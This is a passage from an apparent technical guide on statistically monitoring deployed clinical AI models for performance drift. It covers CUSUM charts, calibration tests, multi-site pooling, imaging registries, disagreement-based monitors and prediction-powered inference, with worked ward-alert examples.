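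The limit should also depend on the size of the site. A small hospital with 4 events a month would need about three years to detect the fall using a limit of 4. With a limit of 2, it would need 14 months and would have a false alarm only about every four and a half years. If the ward alert's hospital ran a chart like this for each of ten equal subgroups, the ten charts together would give a false alarm about every five months.

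The hospital chose in advance to test for a fall to 50%, and no other chart with the same false-alarm rate detects that fall faster on average. This does not hold for falls of other sizes. With a limit of 4, the ward's chart would take about 10 months to detect a fall to 55% and 1.5 months to detect a fall to 40%.

*KAISEN* (2026), which describes software for auditing clinical risk models, tested the trade-off in 48 runs, each with a deliberate shift halfway through. Raising the limit from four to eight standard deviations cut the number of runs with a false alarm from 11 to 3, but it raised the average delay from 1.5 to 2.9 monitoring windows and cut the number of detections from 41 to 38. With a higher limit, a site can therefore miss a change if it stops monitoring too soon.

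The calculations also assume that cases are independent. Bourazas gives an example in which each result has a correlation of 0.5 with the previous one, and a chart that should go 200 observations between false alarms goes only 38. On the ward, repeated events in the same patient could also make false alarms more frequent.

### Allowing for each patient's risk

A chart of raw results can raise an alarm just because the patients have changed. Steiner and colleagues encountered this problem when they studied deaths after 6,994 heart operations at one British centre between 1992 and 1998. Trainee surgeons got the simpler cases, and a senior surgeon took over if an operation went badly. The trainees' death rate was 2.5%, compared with 6.6% overall, so an ordinary CUSUM made them look much better than their colleagues.

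Their risk-adjusted chart gives each patient a score based on the predicted risk of death, p. To detect a doubling of the odds of death, the scores are:

death: ln[2 ÷ (1 + p)]

survival: ln[1 ÷ (1 + p)]

A death adds 0.67 to the sum if the patient's predicted risk was 2.5%, but only 0.26 if the risk was much higher. Survival subtracts almost nothing for the low-risk patient and 0.43 for the high-risk one. With a limit of 4.5, the centre could expect a false alarm about once every 9,600 patients, or nine years.

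Steiner and colleagues trusted the predicted risks and used the chart to monitor the surgeons. The same sum can monitor the predictions instead, because more deaths than predicted could mean that care has worsened or that the predicted risks are too low. The chart alone can't show which. Steiner and colleagues recommend that an independent clinician review the deaths behind an alarm, since the risk model may have left out something important about the patients.

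### The calibration CUSUM

Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, extend this chart to more kinds of calibration error. They describe an error with two numbers, δ and γ, which convert a predicted probability x into the probability that would be right:

g(x) = δxᵞ ÷ [δxᵞ + (1 − x)ᵞ]

On the log-odds scale, δ shifts every prediction by the same amount and γ stretches or compresses them. If both are 1, the predictions are right. With δ = 2 and γ = 1, the true odds are twice the predicted odds, so a prediction of 20% should have been 33%. With δ = 1 and γ = ½, the predictions are too extreme, so 20% should have been 33% and 80% should have been 67%. In the calibration regression described earlier, γ is the slope b and the logarithm of δ is the intercept a.

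The site chooses the smallest error it wants to detect quickly. For each case, it divides the probability of the outcome under the corrected prediction by its probability under the original one, and adds the logarithm of that ratio to a running sum. If δ is 2, an event at a predicted risk of 20% adds ln(0.333 ÷ 0.2) = 0.51, and a non-event subtracts 0.18. As before, the sum cannot fall below zero. Each chart detects one kind of error, so a site that doesn't know which kind to expect needs four charts, one each for δ above 1, δ below 1, γ above 1 and γ below 1.

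The limit changes from case to case because the mix of predicted risks changes. With a fixed limit, a week of high-risk patients could have a different false-alarm rate from a week of low-risk ones. To set the limit at each time point, the computer simulates thousands of possible outcomes, assuming the predictions are right. It adds their scores to simulated sums that have not yet crossed a limit, then sets the new limit so that a share α of the sums exceed it. The chance of a false alarm at each time point, given no earlier alarm, is therefore about α.

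Franck and colleagues used an α of 0.5% in their simulations, which should give a false alarm every 200 time points on average. These are the results with one case per time point.

| Simulated error | Average cases until alarm | Range for the middle 80% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 225 to 234 | about 40 to 500 |
| True odds twice the predicted odds (δ = 2) | 37 | 8 to 76 |
| True odds half the predicted odds (δ = ½) | 38 | 13 to 76 |
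| Predictions too extreme (γ = ½) | 28 | 8 to 57 |
| Predictions not extreme enough (γ = 2) | 43 | 26 to 72 |

The charts detected errors quickly and kept the false-alarm rate close to its target, but conditions were favourable. The researchers tuned each chart to the exact error they had introduced, and the errors were large. If every patient on the ward had a 4% risk, doubling the odds would mean 77 deteriorations a month instead of 40. The simulated predictions were also spread evenly between 0 and 1. Most ward patients have a low risk, and a low-risk patient who stays well adds little evidence.

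Franck and colleagues also tested the chart on a neural network that distinguishes photographs of vehicles from photographs of animals. They trained and recalibrated the network without any images of birds or aeroplanes. The chart raised no alarm during the first 3,500 monitored images, which also contained neither. Birds or aeroplanes then made up half of the images, and the chart raised an alarm 33 images later. A smaller share of unfamiliar images would have taken longer to detect. Only two of the four charts raised an alarm, so a site using only one could have missed the problem.

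The method needs only probabilities and outcomes, so it suits commercial models whose workings the hospital can't inspect. Franck and colleagues advise sites to find the cause of an alarm before recalibrating the model. Recalibration would have adjusted the network's probabilities without enabling it to recognise an aeroplane.

### Tests that stay valid however often a site looks

A CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm even if nothing changes. Other methods limit the chance of ever raising one. For auditing, Zhou and colleagues use a running bet that raises an alarm when the stake reaches 20. On the ward, each missed event would multiply the stake by 1.25 and each caught event would multiply it by 0.83. The logarithms of these multipliers are the CUSUM scores, but unlike the CUSUM, the bet never resets. The chance of a false alarm stays within 5% even if the hospital checks the stake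 after every event for decades.

This guarantee can make detection much slower. After a year at 60% sensitivity, a typical stake would have shrunk to about 1/16,000. If sensitivity then fell to 50%, the stake would take more than 15 months to reach 20, while a CUSUM with a limit of 4 would take 3.7 months to reach its limit.

*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) introduces PITMonitor, which reduces this handicap by dividing the stake between every possible starting point. Half goes on a bet that starts with the first case, a sixth on one that starts with the second, a twelfth on one that starts with the third, and so on. The shares add up to 1, so the lifetime guarantee still holds.

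PITMonitor bets on where each outcome falls within the model's prediction. If a model gives a 90% chance that a patient will leave the hospital within six days, and the patient leaves after exactly six, the outcome's position is 0.9. Statisticians call this the probability integral transform, or PIT. PITMonitor ranks each new position among all the earlier ones. If the relation between predictions and outcomes has not changed, every rank is equally likely. After a change, some ranks become more common, and bets based on the pattern of recent ranks start to win.

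Farran compared PITMonitor with seven existing detectors on artificial data. Each of the 10,000 test streams had 2,500 cases before a change and 2,500 after it. The table shows the three detectors with the lowest false-alarm rates, including PITMonitor.

| Detector | Streams with a false alarm before the change | Average delay, sudden change | Average delay, gradual change | Average delay, change that began in part of the data |
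|---|---|---|---|---|
| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 77 cases | 189 cases | 1,919 cases |
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 27 cases | 27 cases | 115 cases |
| HDDM_A | 6.0% | 60 cases | 168 cases | 2,032 cases |

PITMonitor detected the change in every stream that had not already produced a false alarm. HDDM_A detected the third kind of change in only about half of the streams.

ADWIN, which monitors a window of recent results and adjusts the window's length, was faster than PITMonitor and raised fewer false alarms. Farran points out that ADWIN's guarantee covers one window at a time, so false alarms could accumulate over a longer stream. This concern is reasonable, but the experiment stopped at 5,000 cases and did not show such a buildup. On this evidence, a site that expects to replace its model within a few years has little reason to prefer PITMonitor for its speed or accuracy.

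Four of the other detectors raised false alarms in about 90% or more of streams. One was the Page–Hinkley test, which Franck and colleagues identify as mathematically equivalent to a CUSUM. Farran had left every existing detector at its software's default settings, so the result is a warning against using a CUSUM without choosing its limit, not evidence against CUSUMs in general.

PITMonitor's main drawback for a hospital is that it can't distinguish improvement from decline. It could raise an alarm if the ward alert had always overstated risk and a change made its probabilities accurate. It also wouldn't detect an overstatement of risk that had stayed the same since the first day, because it only detects changes. After an alarm, staff can compare the positions before and after the estimated date of the change to see whether calibration got better or worse. The estimated date was accurate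 for sudden changes (an average error of 1 case) and gradual changes (7 cases), but not for changes that began in one part of the data and spread.

Long stable periods also slow detection, because new results have to stand out against a larger history. Farran tested only predictions of a quantity, so the results may not apply to a system that predicts whether an event will happen.

### A calibration test for each month or quarter

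A site that reviews its system at fixed intervals may prefer one thorough test per period. The usual choice is the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which sorts patients into groups by predicted risk. For each group, it compares the observed number of events, O, with the expected number, E:

r = (O − E) ÷ √V

V is the sum of p(1 − p) over the patients in the group, where p is each patient's predicted risk. The test adds up r² across the groups. In the earlier calibration example, the ward system predicted 32 events among the 100 flagged stays and 8 among the other 900, but 24 and 16 occurred. If predicted risks are equal within each group, r is −1.7 for the first group and 2.8 for the second, and the squares add up to 11. If the predictions were right, a total at least this large would occur about 0.4% of the time.

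The result can depend on the number of groups. *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression* (Ebrahim, 2026) proposes an alternative, EDGE, which fits a smooth curve through the values of r. When a site checks an existing model on new patients, EDGE tests for an error in the overall level, a tilt, a bend or a double bend, and using more groups doesn't add to these patterns.

Ebrahim tried both tests on 34,994 diabetes patients, using a model that predicts readmission within 30 days. EDGE detected miscalibration with all eight numbers of groups tried, from 10 to 2,000, while the Hosmer–Lemeshow test detected it with only five. For most patients the error was less than one percentage point, so a statistically significant result in a large sample may not matter to patients. Comparing predicted and actual readmission rates within each group is more useful. For example, the model predicted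 that 16.9% of the highest-risk tenth of patients would be readmitted, and 15.2% were.

EDGE also tolerates a few data-entry errors. In a simulation based on the same patients, about twelve wrong counts of previous admissions raised the false-alarm rate of one standard test from 5% to 45%. EDGE's rate, with ten groups, stayed at about 5%. This helps when a site wants to know whether the model itself is sound. But a patient with a wrong count still gets a wrong prediction, so the site needs separate checks on its data.

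The software needs only four running totals per group: observed events, expected events, V and the number of patients. If the totals start at launch, several good years can hide a recent decline, so Ebrahim recommends restarting them each month or quarter. In another simulation, EDGE detected a model with a calibration slope of 0.8 in 99% of runs after 2,000 patients.

Repeated testing causes false alarms here too. Testing the accumulating totals ten times at the 5% level gave a false-alarm rate of 21%. Ten independent tests would have given 40%, but these tests shared most of their data. Testing at the 0.5% level each time reduced the rate to 3%.

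### Comparing with a baseline or with a requirement

Dolin and colleagues argue that hypothesis tests should be standard practice for monitoring clinical AI. They describe current monitoring as manual and sporadic, with clinicians often noticing a problem after it has caused harm. A formal test has a stated false-alarm rate and a stated chance of detecting a given decline, and another team can repeat it. Their paper does not report a trial of the approach.

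A test can check whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerable amount since a baseline period, or whether it is now below a fixed requirement. Suppose a ward tolerates a fall of 5 percentage points from a baseline sensitivity of 60% and requires a sensitivity of at least 50%. If sensitivity falls to 52%, the system fails the comparison with the baseline but still meets the requirement. A system that has had a sensitivity of 48% since launch has not deteriorated but has never met the requirement.

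A site needs to compare the system's performance with both the requirement and the baseline. The requirement determines whether the system is fit to use, while a fall from the baseline is a reason to investigate before the system fails the requirement. The baseline should stay fixed until the site deliberately replaces it. If the ward used each year's result as the next year's baseline, sensitivity could go from 60% to 56%, 52% and 48% without falling by more than 5 points in any year. Steiner and colleagues made the same objection to an earlier surgical chart that continually updated its estimate of normal performance.

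Tolerating a small fall in reliability prevents alarms over trivial changes, but it requires more data. A single test needs 151 events to distinguish a sensitivity of 50% from 60%, and about 615 to distinguish 50% from 55%. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) builds a similar tolerance into a test that a site can check continuously.

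Both of Dolin and colleagues' tests start by assuming that performance is acceptable, so a site with few events will rarely get an alarm. The absence of an alarm does not demonstrate sustained performance, although Dolin and colleagues suggest that the comparison with the baseline can demonstrate it. To do so, the site would have to reverse the test by assuming that performance had fallen too far and checking whether the data ruled that out. With 24 of 40 events flagged, the ward could not rule out a sensitivity below 50%.

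Dolin and colleagues would test first for a change in the data and then, if they found one, for a fall in performance. They acknowledge that tests on many variables at once can have little power. The first test could therefore miss a change that lowers performance, so a site that already has outcomes should test performance directly.

They also consider letting the model update itself continually, which would avoid waiting for an alarm. They object that a self-updating model needs a steady supply of outcomes, can adapt to random noise and leaves the hospital without a fixed version to evaluate. These are good reasons to keep an independent test even if the model updates itself.

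### What each method offers a site

The delays below come from different calculations and experiments, so only the first two rows are directly comparable.

| Method | Data needed | Delay | False alarms | What an alarm tells the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly test, alarm at 18 or fewer of 40 events | Whether the system flagged each event | 3.1 months for a fall to 50% | One every 25 months | Sensitivity was probably below 60% that month |
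| Sensitivity CUSUM, limit 4 | The same, in order | 3.7 months for a fall to 50% | One every 62 months | Sensitivity has probably fallen, with an estimated start date |
| Calibration CUSUM | Probability and outcome for every case | 28 to 43 cases for large errors | One every 200 or so time points, adjustable | Predictions are probably wrong, often in the direction the site chose to monitor |
| PITMonitor | Full prediction and outcome for every case | 77 to 1,919 cases | At most a 5% chance over the system's lifetime | Calibration has changed, for better or worse |
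| EDGE | Four totals per risk group | Until the next scheduled test | 5% per test, unless the site divides it between tests | Predictions were wrong in that period, and in which risk groups |

A sensitivity CUSUM would be the best first test for the ward alert, because the hospital most wants to prevent missed events. A quarterly calibration test would add information from the patients who did not deteriorate. AUROC is less convenient to monitor continuously because the hospital can calculate it only for a batch of patients.

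Sites can also use CUSUMs when outputs cannot be scored automatically. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* proposes charting how often clinicians disagree with an automated judge when they audit a random sample of its decisions. A rise could mean that the judge, the system it checks or the mix of cases has changed. As with the surgical charts, staff would have to examine the cases to find out which.

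### Waiting for outcomes

All these delays exclude the time the site waits to learn the outcomes. A CUSUM with a limit of 4 detects the fall after 3.7 months if outcomes are known immediately, 4.7 months if the ward needs a month to confirm whether a patient deteriorated, and 6.7 months if it needs three. At 50% sensitivity the system misses four more events a month than at 60%, so before the alarm it would miss about 15 extra events with immediate outcomes, 19 with a one-month wait and 27 with a three-month wait.

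Lowering the limit can recover some of this time. With a limit of 2 and a one-month wait for outcomes, detection would take about 2.4 months, but false alarms would come every 5 months. No choice of limit can reduce the delay below the time it takes to learn the outcome.

Outcomes that arrive at different speeds can also distort the chart. Nurses may confirm a caught event the same day, while a missed one may be found only when somebody reviews the patient's record six weeks later. If the hospital enters results as they arrive, the latest weeks will contain too many catches, and the system will look better than it is. Calibration charts can have the opposite problem. A death within 30 days is known on the day it happens, but survival is known only after 30 days, so a new chart would begin with nothing but deaths. The site can avoid both distortions by waiting the same length of time for every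 case and entering the cases in their original order.

Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, suggest also monitoring an earlier outcome. For a model that predicts survival to 30 days, a hospital could check how well the score predicts survival to 5 days, cutting the wait by 25 days. The earlier outcome need not be a perfect substitute, because an alarm would lead only to an investigation. But the hospital would still need the 30-day results, because a model could become worse at predicting deaths in the second and third weeks while predicting 5-day survival as well as before.

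## Using other sites' data and early warning signals

A hospital with 4 events a month could wait years to find out that an alert has become less reliable. It can partly make up for having so few events by using results from other sites that use the same system. It can also investigate when the system's inputs or scores change, before the outcomes arrive.

### Partial pooling

Suppose many hospitals use the ward alert, and its sensitivity averages 60% across them. One small hospital has recorded 20 events, of which the system flagged 8. Its own data give a sensitivity of 40%, with a 95% interval from 22% to 61%. The hospital could ignore those 20 events and assume 60%, but sites differ too much for that, as the Epic results showed. Partial pooling is a compromise that draws the hospital's figure towards the average:

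estimate = w × site's own rate + (1 − w) × network average

w = τ² ÷ [τ² + p(1 − p)/n]

Here p is the network average, n is the number of events at the site, and τ is the standard deviation of true sensitivity across sites. If τ is 8 percentage points, w is 0.0064 ÷ (0.0064 + 0.012), or 0.35. The estimate is then 0.35 × 40% + 0.65 × 60%, or about 53%, with an interval of roughly 40% to 66%.

The weight can also be written as n ÷ (n + k), where k is p(1 − p)/τ². For this network k is 37.5, so the other sites' data adds as much information as about 38 extra events, or more than nine months of the small hospital's own data. That helps a great deal in the first year but very little later. To measure sensitivity to within 5 points, the hospital would still need about 331 events of its own instead of 369, which would take almost seven years instead of almost eight.

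The hospital's estimate depends heavily on τ, the standard deviation of true sensitivity between sites. The estimate would be 59% if τ were 2 points and 45% if it were 20 points. The network has to estimate τ from measured rates, which also vary by chance. With 40 events per site, chance alone produces a standard deviation of 7.7 points. If the measured rates have a standard deviation of 11 points, τ is about √(11² − 7.7²), or 8 points. A network of four or five sites can't estimate τ well, so its pooled figures are less certain than their intervals indicate.

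### Finding a site that pooling hides

Pooling treats a hospital as similar to the others until its data strongly indicate otherwise. Suppose the small hospital's true sensitivity is 40% because its laboratory results no longer reach the model, and the network requires at least 50%. With 20 events, the pooled estimate drops below 50% only if the system flags 6 or fewer. The system has a 75% chance of flagging more than that, which would make the failing hospital appear to meet the requirement. Pooled estimates are more accurate on average across the network, but they can be less accurate at a hospital with a fault that the others don't share.

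A funnel plot keeps each site's own rate visible. It plots the rate against the number of events, with limits around the network average that narrow as the number grows:

limits = p ± z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

If all sites had the same true sensitivity, about 5% would fall outside the limits by chance with z at 1.96, and only 0.2% with z at 3.09. The stricter limits suit a large network, because two or three of 50 identical sites would fall outside the looser ones. The next table shows both methods applied to hospitals where the system flagged 40% of events.

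| Events flagged | Partially pooled estimate | 95% funnel limits | 99.8% funnel limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 20 | 53% | 39% to 81% | 26% to 94% |
| 20 of 50 | 49% | 46% to 74% | 39% to 81% |
| 40 of 100 | 45% | 50% to 70% | 45% to 75% |
| 80 of 200 | 43% | 53% to 67% | 49% to 71% |

The hospital with 20 events is inside both sets of limits, so the funnel plot doesn't prove that it is failing. But its rate of 40% is near the edge of the funnel, which is a reason to check the data feed and review more charts. A table of pooled estimates would show an unremarkable 53% for this hospital.

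Large sites have the opposite problem, because the limits assume that every site has the same true sensitivity. If τ is 8 points, about 44% of hospitals with 200 events would fall outside the 95% limits. Adding τ² to the variance under the square root allows for ordinary differences between sites and widens the limits for these hospitals to 43% to 77%. A site outside the wider limits is unusual even for a network whose sites vary this much. The hospital with 80 of 200, or 40%, is still outside them.

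Neither method replaces a fixed requirement. If an update lowered sensitivity to 45% everywhere, the average would fall too, so no hospital would stand out.

### Registries

In November 2024, the American College of Radiology launched Assess-AI, a national registry for monitoring imaging AI in everyday use. Participating sites send it the AI's results, the radiologists' reports with identifying details removed, patient demographics and information about each scan. The registry covers 12 uses, including detecting brain haemorrhage, pulmonary embolism and spinal fractures, according to an announcement that The ICE Community republished.

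The registry compares the AI's result with the radiologist's report, not with a later diagnosis. According to the American College of Radiology's *Assess-AI FAQs*, a language model reads each report and answers a question such as whether the radiologist reports a haemorrhage. The registry then calculates concordance, the share of cases in which that answer matches the AI's result. The College calls these answers "surrogate ground truth" because no radiologist has annotated the reports.

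Like plain accuracy, concordance can stay high despite a serious fault when the disease is rare. If 50 of 1,000 head scans show a haemorrhage and the AI's sensitivity falls from 90% to 70%, the AI misses ten more haemorrhages, but concordance falls by only one percentage point. Concordance can also be high because the radiologist saw the AI's result before writing the report.

When the AI and the radiologist disagree, a local reviewer can open the scan, the report and the AI output together to work out why (Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten, 2026, *ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI*). This review can settle which of them made the mistake, but it can't find a haemorrhage that both missed, because the registry counts that case as concordant. To find those cases, a site needs to review a random sample of concordant cases. The registry also tracks model versions and breaks results down by patient group and scanner.

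The registry's comparison chart shows a site's concordance beside the national rate and its 95% confidence interval (Stjepanovic, 2025, *Assess-AI Report User Guide*). The chart should not be read as a funnel plot, because the interval describes uncertainty about the national average and narrows as more sites join. If national concordance is 95% across 50,000 cases, the interval extends about 0.2 points either way. For a site with 200 cases and a true concordance of exactly 95%, the observed rate would fall outside that interval nearly nine times in ten. Funnel limits, which account for the site's own number of cases, would extend about 3 points either way.

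Most other registries hold less information about performance. The Royal College of Radiologists' registry in Britain lists AI products and where hospitals have deployed them, according to *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*. The Coalition for Health AI, an American industry group, plans to have health systems share agreed measures of local performance, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI embarks on post-deployment monitoring for AI as FDA oversight lags*. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the patient-safety organisation ECRI said it would work with the FDA to track AI devices and was looking for hospitals to help develop a framework. The American College of Radiology is also working on extending Assess-AI to cover models that draft whole reports. A single yes-or-no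 comparison won't be enough for those models, since one draft can contain many findings.

### FAMOS at two NHS trusts

Sites can also share monitoring results without sending patient data to a central registry. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues tested such a system at two large NHS trusts in Britain (*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, 2026). Each trust used two commercial AI products to process old chest X-rays on its own computers (898 at site 1 and 564 at site 2). Only aggregated results left the trusts. The study tracked the images, the AI's findings and how often readers agreed with the AI, but it had no reference outcomes.

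For the images, the software converted each X-ray into a list of numbers and measured its distance from the average. It marked 78 of the 898 X-rays at site 1 as outliers. Most of these had problems such as poor positioning, so the method could help a radiology department improve its images. But the number of outliers is weak evidence of whether the images had changed, because the researchers based the cut-off on the most unusual tenth of these same X-rays. With a cut-off set this way, slightly fewer than 10% would be outliers in almost any collection.

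Luis and colleagues also ran CUSUM charts on the AI's findings, adjusted for age and sex. Each chart tested for a doubling or halving of the odds that the AI would report a particular finding. Most remained stable. One product began to report diffuse upper airspace opacity more often, and aortic arch calcification and unfolded aorta less often. The other began to report mediastinal masses more often. Each chart had about a 5% chance of a false alarm. They did not correct for the number of charts, and they acknowledge that some alarms may be due to chance.

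The image and CUSUM results cover only site 1 because the platform deleted raw data after 30 days and the researchers tried to extract site 2's data too late. A hospital that waits 90 days for outcomes would have the same problem if its logs expired after 30 days.

Four readers at each site accepted or rejected the AI's output on 180 X-rays apiece, over ten sessions in three months. Agreement with the AI stayed at about 72% at site 1, but at site 2 it rose from about 70% to just over 80%, according to the fitted model. The readers at site 1 were experienced radiographers working in dedicated sessions, while those at site 2 were trainee radiologists who fitted the reviews around clinical work and on-call shifts. Agreement may have risen at site 2 because tired or inexperienced readers began to defer to the AI, or because they learned when it was right.

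Luis and colleagues say that their design can't separate these explanations. The evidence for any difference is also weak. Based on the reported standard errors, the gap between the two trends is barely statistically significant, and no individual reader's chart crossed its limits. At site 2, one reader drifted towards the AI and another away from it. Several of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, which makes the platform. The study is good evidence that two trusts can run this kind of monitoring, but doesn't test whether an alarm would have revealed a loss of accuracy.

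### Signals available before outcomes

A site can calculate four kinds of signal as soon as the system produces its outputs. On the ward, they might look like this.

| Signal | Example on the ward | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Change in inputs | The share of patients with no recent blood test rises from 10% to 30% | Doctors are ordering fewer unnecessary tests |
| Change in scores | Alerts rise from 100 to 140 a month | Patients are sicker, and the alerts are correct |
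| Disagreement among models | A second model disagrees about more patients | The second model has deteriorated |
| Estimated accuracy | The average predicted risk among flagged patients falls from 24% to 18% | The probabilities are wrong |

Estimated accuracy is calculated from the model's own probabilities, which predict how often it will be right if it is well calibrated. For example, if the probabilities add up to 24 for the 100 flagged patients and 40 for all 1,000 patients, the hospital can expect a PPV of 24% and a sensitivity of 24/40, or 60%. These estimates are only as good as the calibration. In the earlier calibration example, the system predicted 32 events among the flagged stays and 8 among the rest, so the same method would estimate a sensitivity of 80%, but the true figure was 60%.

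Disagreement among models can be just as hard to interpret. In *New Epochs in AI Supervision*, Venugopal, Gupta and colleagues (2023) compared three commercial models that looked for consolidation, a sign of pneumonia, on 3,993 chest X-rays from one clinic. They measured differences between score distributions with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. Each model's scores changed sharply between May and June 2020, after COVID-19 had reached the clinic. The divergence from the previous month was 0.44 to 0.51, up from at most 0.18 in earlier months.

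The models' relations to one another also changed, but in opposite directions.

| Models compared | May 2020 | June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.112 | 0.272 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.515 | 0.173 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.568 | 0.228 |

A clinic that compared model 1 only with model 2 would have received an alarm, while one that compared it only with model 3 would have concluded that model 1 was doing better than ever. Venugopal and colleagues, who work for a company that sells AI monitoring, suggest that model 3 had always overreported consolidation and that the pandemic made its results look right, but they had no reference outcomes to check this against.

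### Stanford's ensemble monitor

Disagreement is more useful when a site has tested it against known outcomes. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) trained five neural networks on up to 18,370 public head scans to detect bleeding inside the skull. They ran the networks alongside an FDA-cleared commercial product and counted how many agreed with its result on each scan. The method needs only the product's output, so it works even when the vendor keeps the model secret.

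The test used 2,919 scans from Stanford, 1,315 of which showed a haemorrhage.

| | Product right | Product wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five networks agreed with the product | 1,479 | 138 | 8.5% |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 | 34.9% |

Errors were four times as likely when there was disagreement, so disagreement is a good way to choose scans for a closer look. But 138 of the product's 592 errors (23%) occurred when the product and all five networks agreed. The detailed counts imply that 117 of those were missed haemorrhages. Most of the missed bleeds were very subtle. Fang and colleagues warn that complete agreement on a wrong answer could give clinicians false confidence.

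The error rates also depend on the mix of scans. Haemorrhages were present in 45% of the test scans, but in only 16.7% of the head scans in a recent check at Stanford. About one in eight test scans that everyone called clear contained a haemorrhage, but at Stanford's rate it would be about one in thirty.

The researchers then estimated what would happen if radiologists reviewed the scans with the least agreement and always corrected the product's mistakes. They counted a review as a false alarm if the product's result was already right.

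| Share of scans with haemorrhage | Product reports a haemorrhage: relative gain in accuracy | False alarms | Product reports none: relative gain in accuracy | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| 15% | 11% | 0.45% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 38% | 0.14% | 0.41% | 1.4% |

When the product reports a haemorrhage, a warning is worthwhile at all three rates. When it reports none and haemorrhages are rare, most warnings waste the radiologist's time. But comparing the percentages directly understates the value of these warnings, because a missed haemorrhage can kill, while an unnecessary review takes a few minutes. Net benefit would be a better basis for the decision.

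A hospital could also chart the monthly share of scans with full agreement. Fang and colleagues propose this, but their experiment tested only individual scans. In *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) add that the monitor's performance differed by sex, age and race, and that each new use needs its own labelled training data. A fall in agreement could therefore mean only that the hospital is seeing more patients from groups for which the monitor works less well.

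### The D3M method

Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M) looks for disagreement within a single model. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues designed it to raise an alarm when a change in the inputs makes the model less accurate, but not when the change is harmless (*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, 2025).

The developers train the model so that its last layer can generate many slightly different sets of predictions. Before launch, they draw batches of ordinary cases and have the model generate, say, K sets of predictions for each batch. For every set, they calculate the share of cases on which it differs from the model's main prediction, and they record the largest share:

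φ = largest, over the K sets, of (cases that differ from the main prediction ÷ cases in the batch)

Once the model is in use, the site calculates φ for each new batch. An alarm sounds if φ reaches the top 10% of the values recorded before launch. The idea is that the sets can differ much more on unfamiliar cases than on familiar ones.

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three collections in which they knew accuracy had fallen. The table shows how often it raised an alarm, with the false-alarm rate held below 10%.

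| Test data | 10 cases | 20 cases | 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records from different hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| Everyday photographs collected anew | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| Lymph node slides from different hospitals | 89% | 93% | 99% |

Detecting a fall using 50 cases and no outcomes is impressive when the ward needs 151 events to detect a 10-point fall in sensitivity. But the results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points for 50 heart disease records. An older method called Detectron detected the change more often in six of the nine tests, although it needs the original training data and has to adjust the model during monitoring, which many hospitals couldn't do.

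The researchers also used hospital records to predict death within 14 days. They trained a model on patients from before 2018 and applied it to later half-year periods. Its performance hardly fell, and D3M raised few alarms, while some other methods reacted to the harmless changes. They then trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups with increasing proportions of older patients. Performance dropped clearly, and all the methods raised alarms.

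The false-alarm rate applies to each batch, so a hospital that tested a batch every week would probably want larger batches and a stricter limit. The hospital would also need a model built for D3M, which rules out most commercial products unless the vendor cooperates.

### Changes that these signals cannot detect

D3M's definition of deterioration requires the inputs to have changed, but a model can also become less reliable when they haven't. Suppose a new infection makes some of the ward's patients deteriorate without the usual warning signs. The next month, the mix of measurements and scores is the same, and the system again produces 100 alerts. There are still 40 events, but only 12 have an alert. Sensitivity has fallen from 60% to 30%, and PPV from 24% to 12%.

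No signal in this section would move. The joint distribution of inputs x and outcomes y has two parts:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y given x)

The scores, the ensemble's votes, D3M's φ and the estimated accuracy are all calculated from x. If P(x) stays the same, so do their distributions, even if P(y given x) changes. Adding more models or more sensitive statistics doesn't help detect such a change, because the missing information is in the outcomes.

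The signals can also change when reliability hasn't, so they are best used to decide when to check more closely. After an alarm, the ward could bring forward its next chart review or adjudicate 100 stays instead of 50. If a month passes without an alarm, the ward should keep collecting outcomes at the usual rate and should not record that month in the reliability profile as evidence that the system works.

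### Prediction-powered inference

Since outcomes are indispensable, the remaining question is how to get more of them from the same number of expert reviews. Language models can label thousands of cases cheaply, but they make mistakes. Prediction-powered inference uses a random sample of expert labels to measure those mistakes and subtract them. For a mean, such as the share of an assistant's answers that are right, the formula is:

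estimate = (1/N) × Σ f(xⱼ) + (1/n) × Σ [yᵢ − f(xᵢ)]

The first sum adds the machine's labels, f, for N cases that no expert has checked. The second covers n cases with both kinds of label and adds the differences between the expert's label, y, and the machine's. The 95% margin is approximately:

margin = 1.96 × √[variance of f ÷ N + variance of (y − f) ÷ n]

Suppose a language model grades 10,000 of the assistant's answers and marks 91% as right. Experts check a random sample of 200 other answers and mark 160 as right, while the model marks 180 of the same 200 as right. The model's score on this sample is 10 percentage points too high, so the corrected estimate of the assistant's accuracy is 81%.

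The gain in precision depends on how often the judge and the experts disagree. The second row of the table uses the example above, and the third uses a better judge.

| Method | Disagreements in 200 answers | Margin | Expert reviews needed for the same margin without a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts only | – | 5.5 points | 200 |
| Judge that marks 24 wrong answers right and 4 right answers wrong | 28 | 5.0 points | about 240 |
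| Judge that marks 6 wrong answers right and 2 right answers wrong | 8 | 2.9 points | about 750 |

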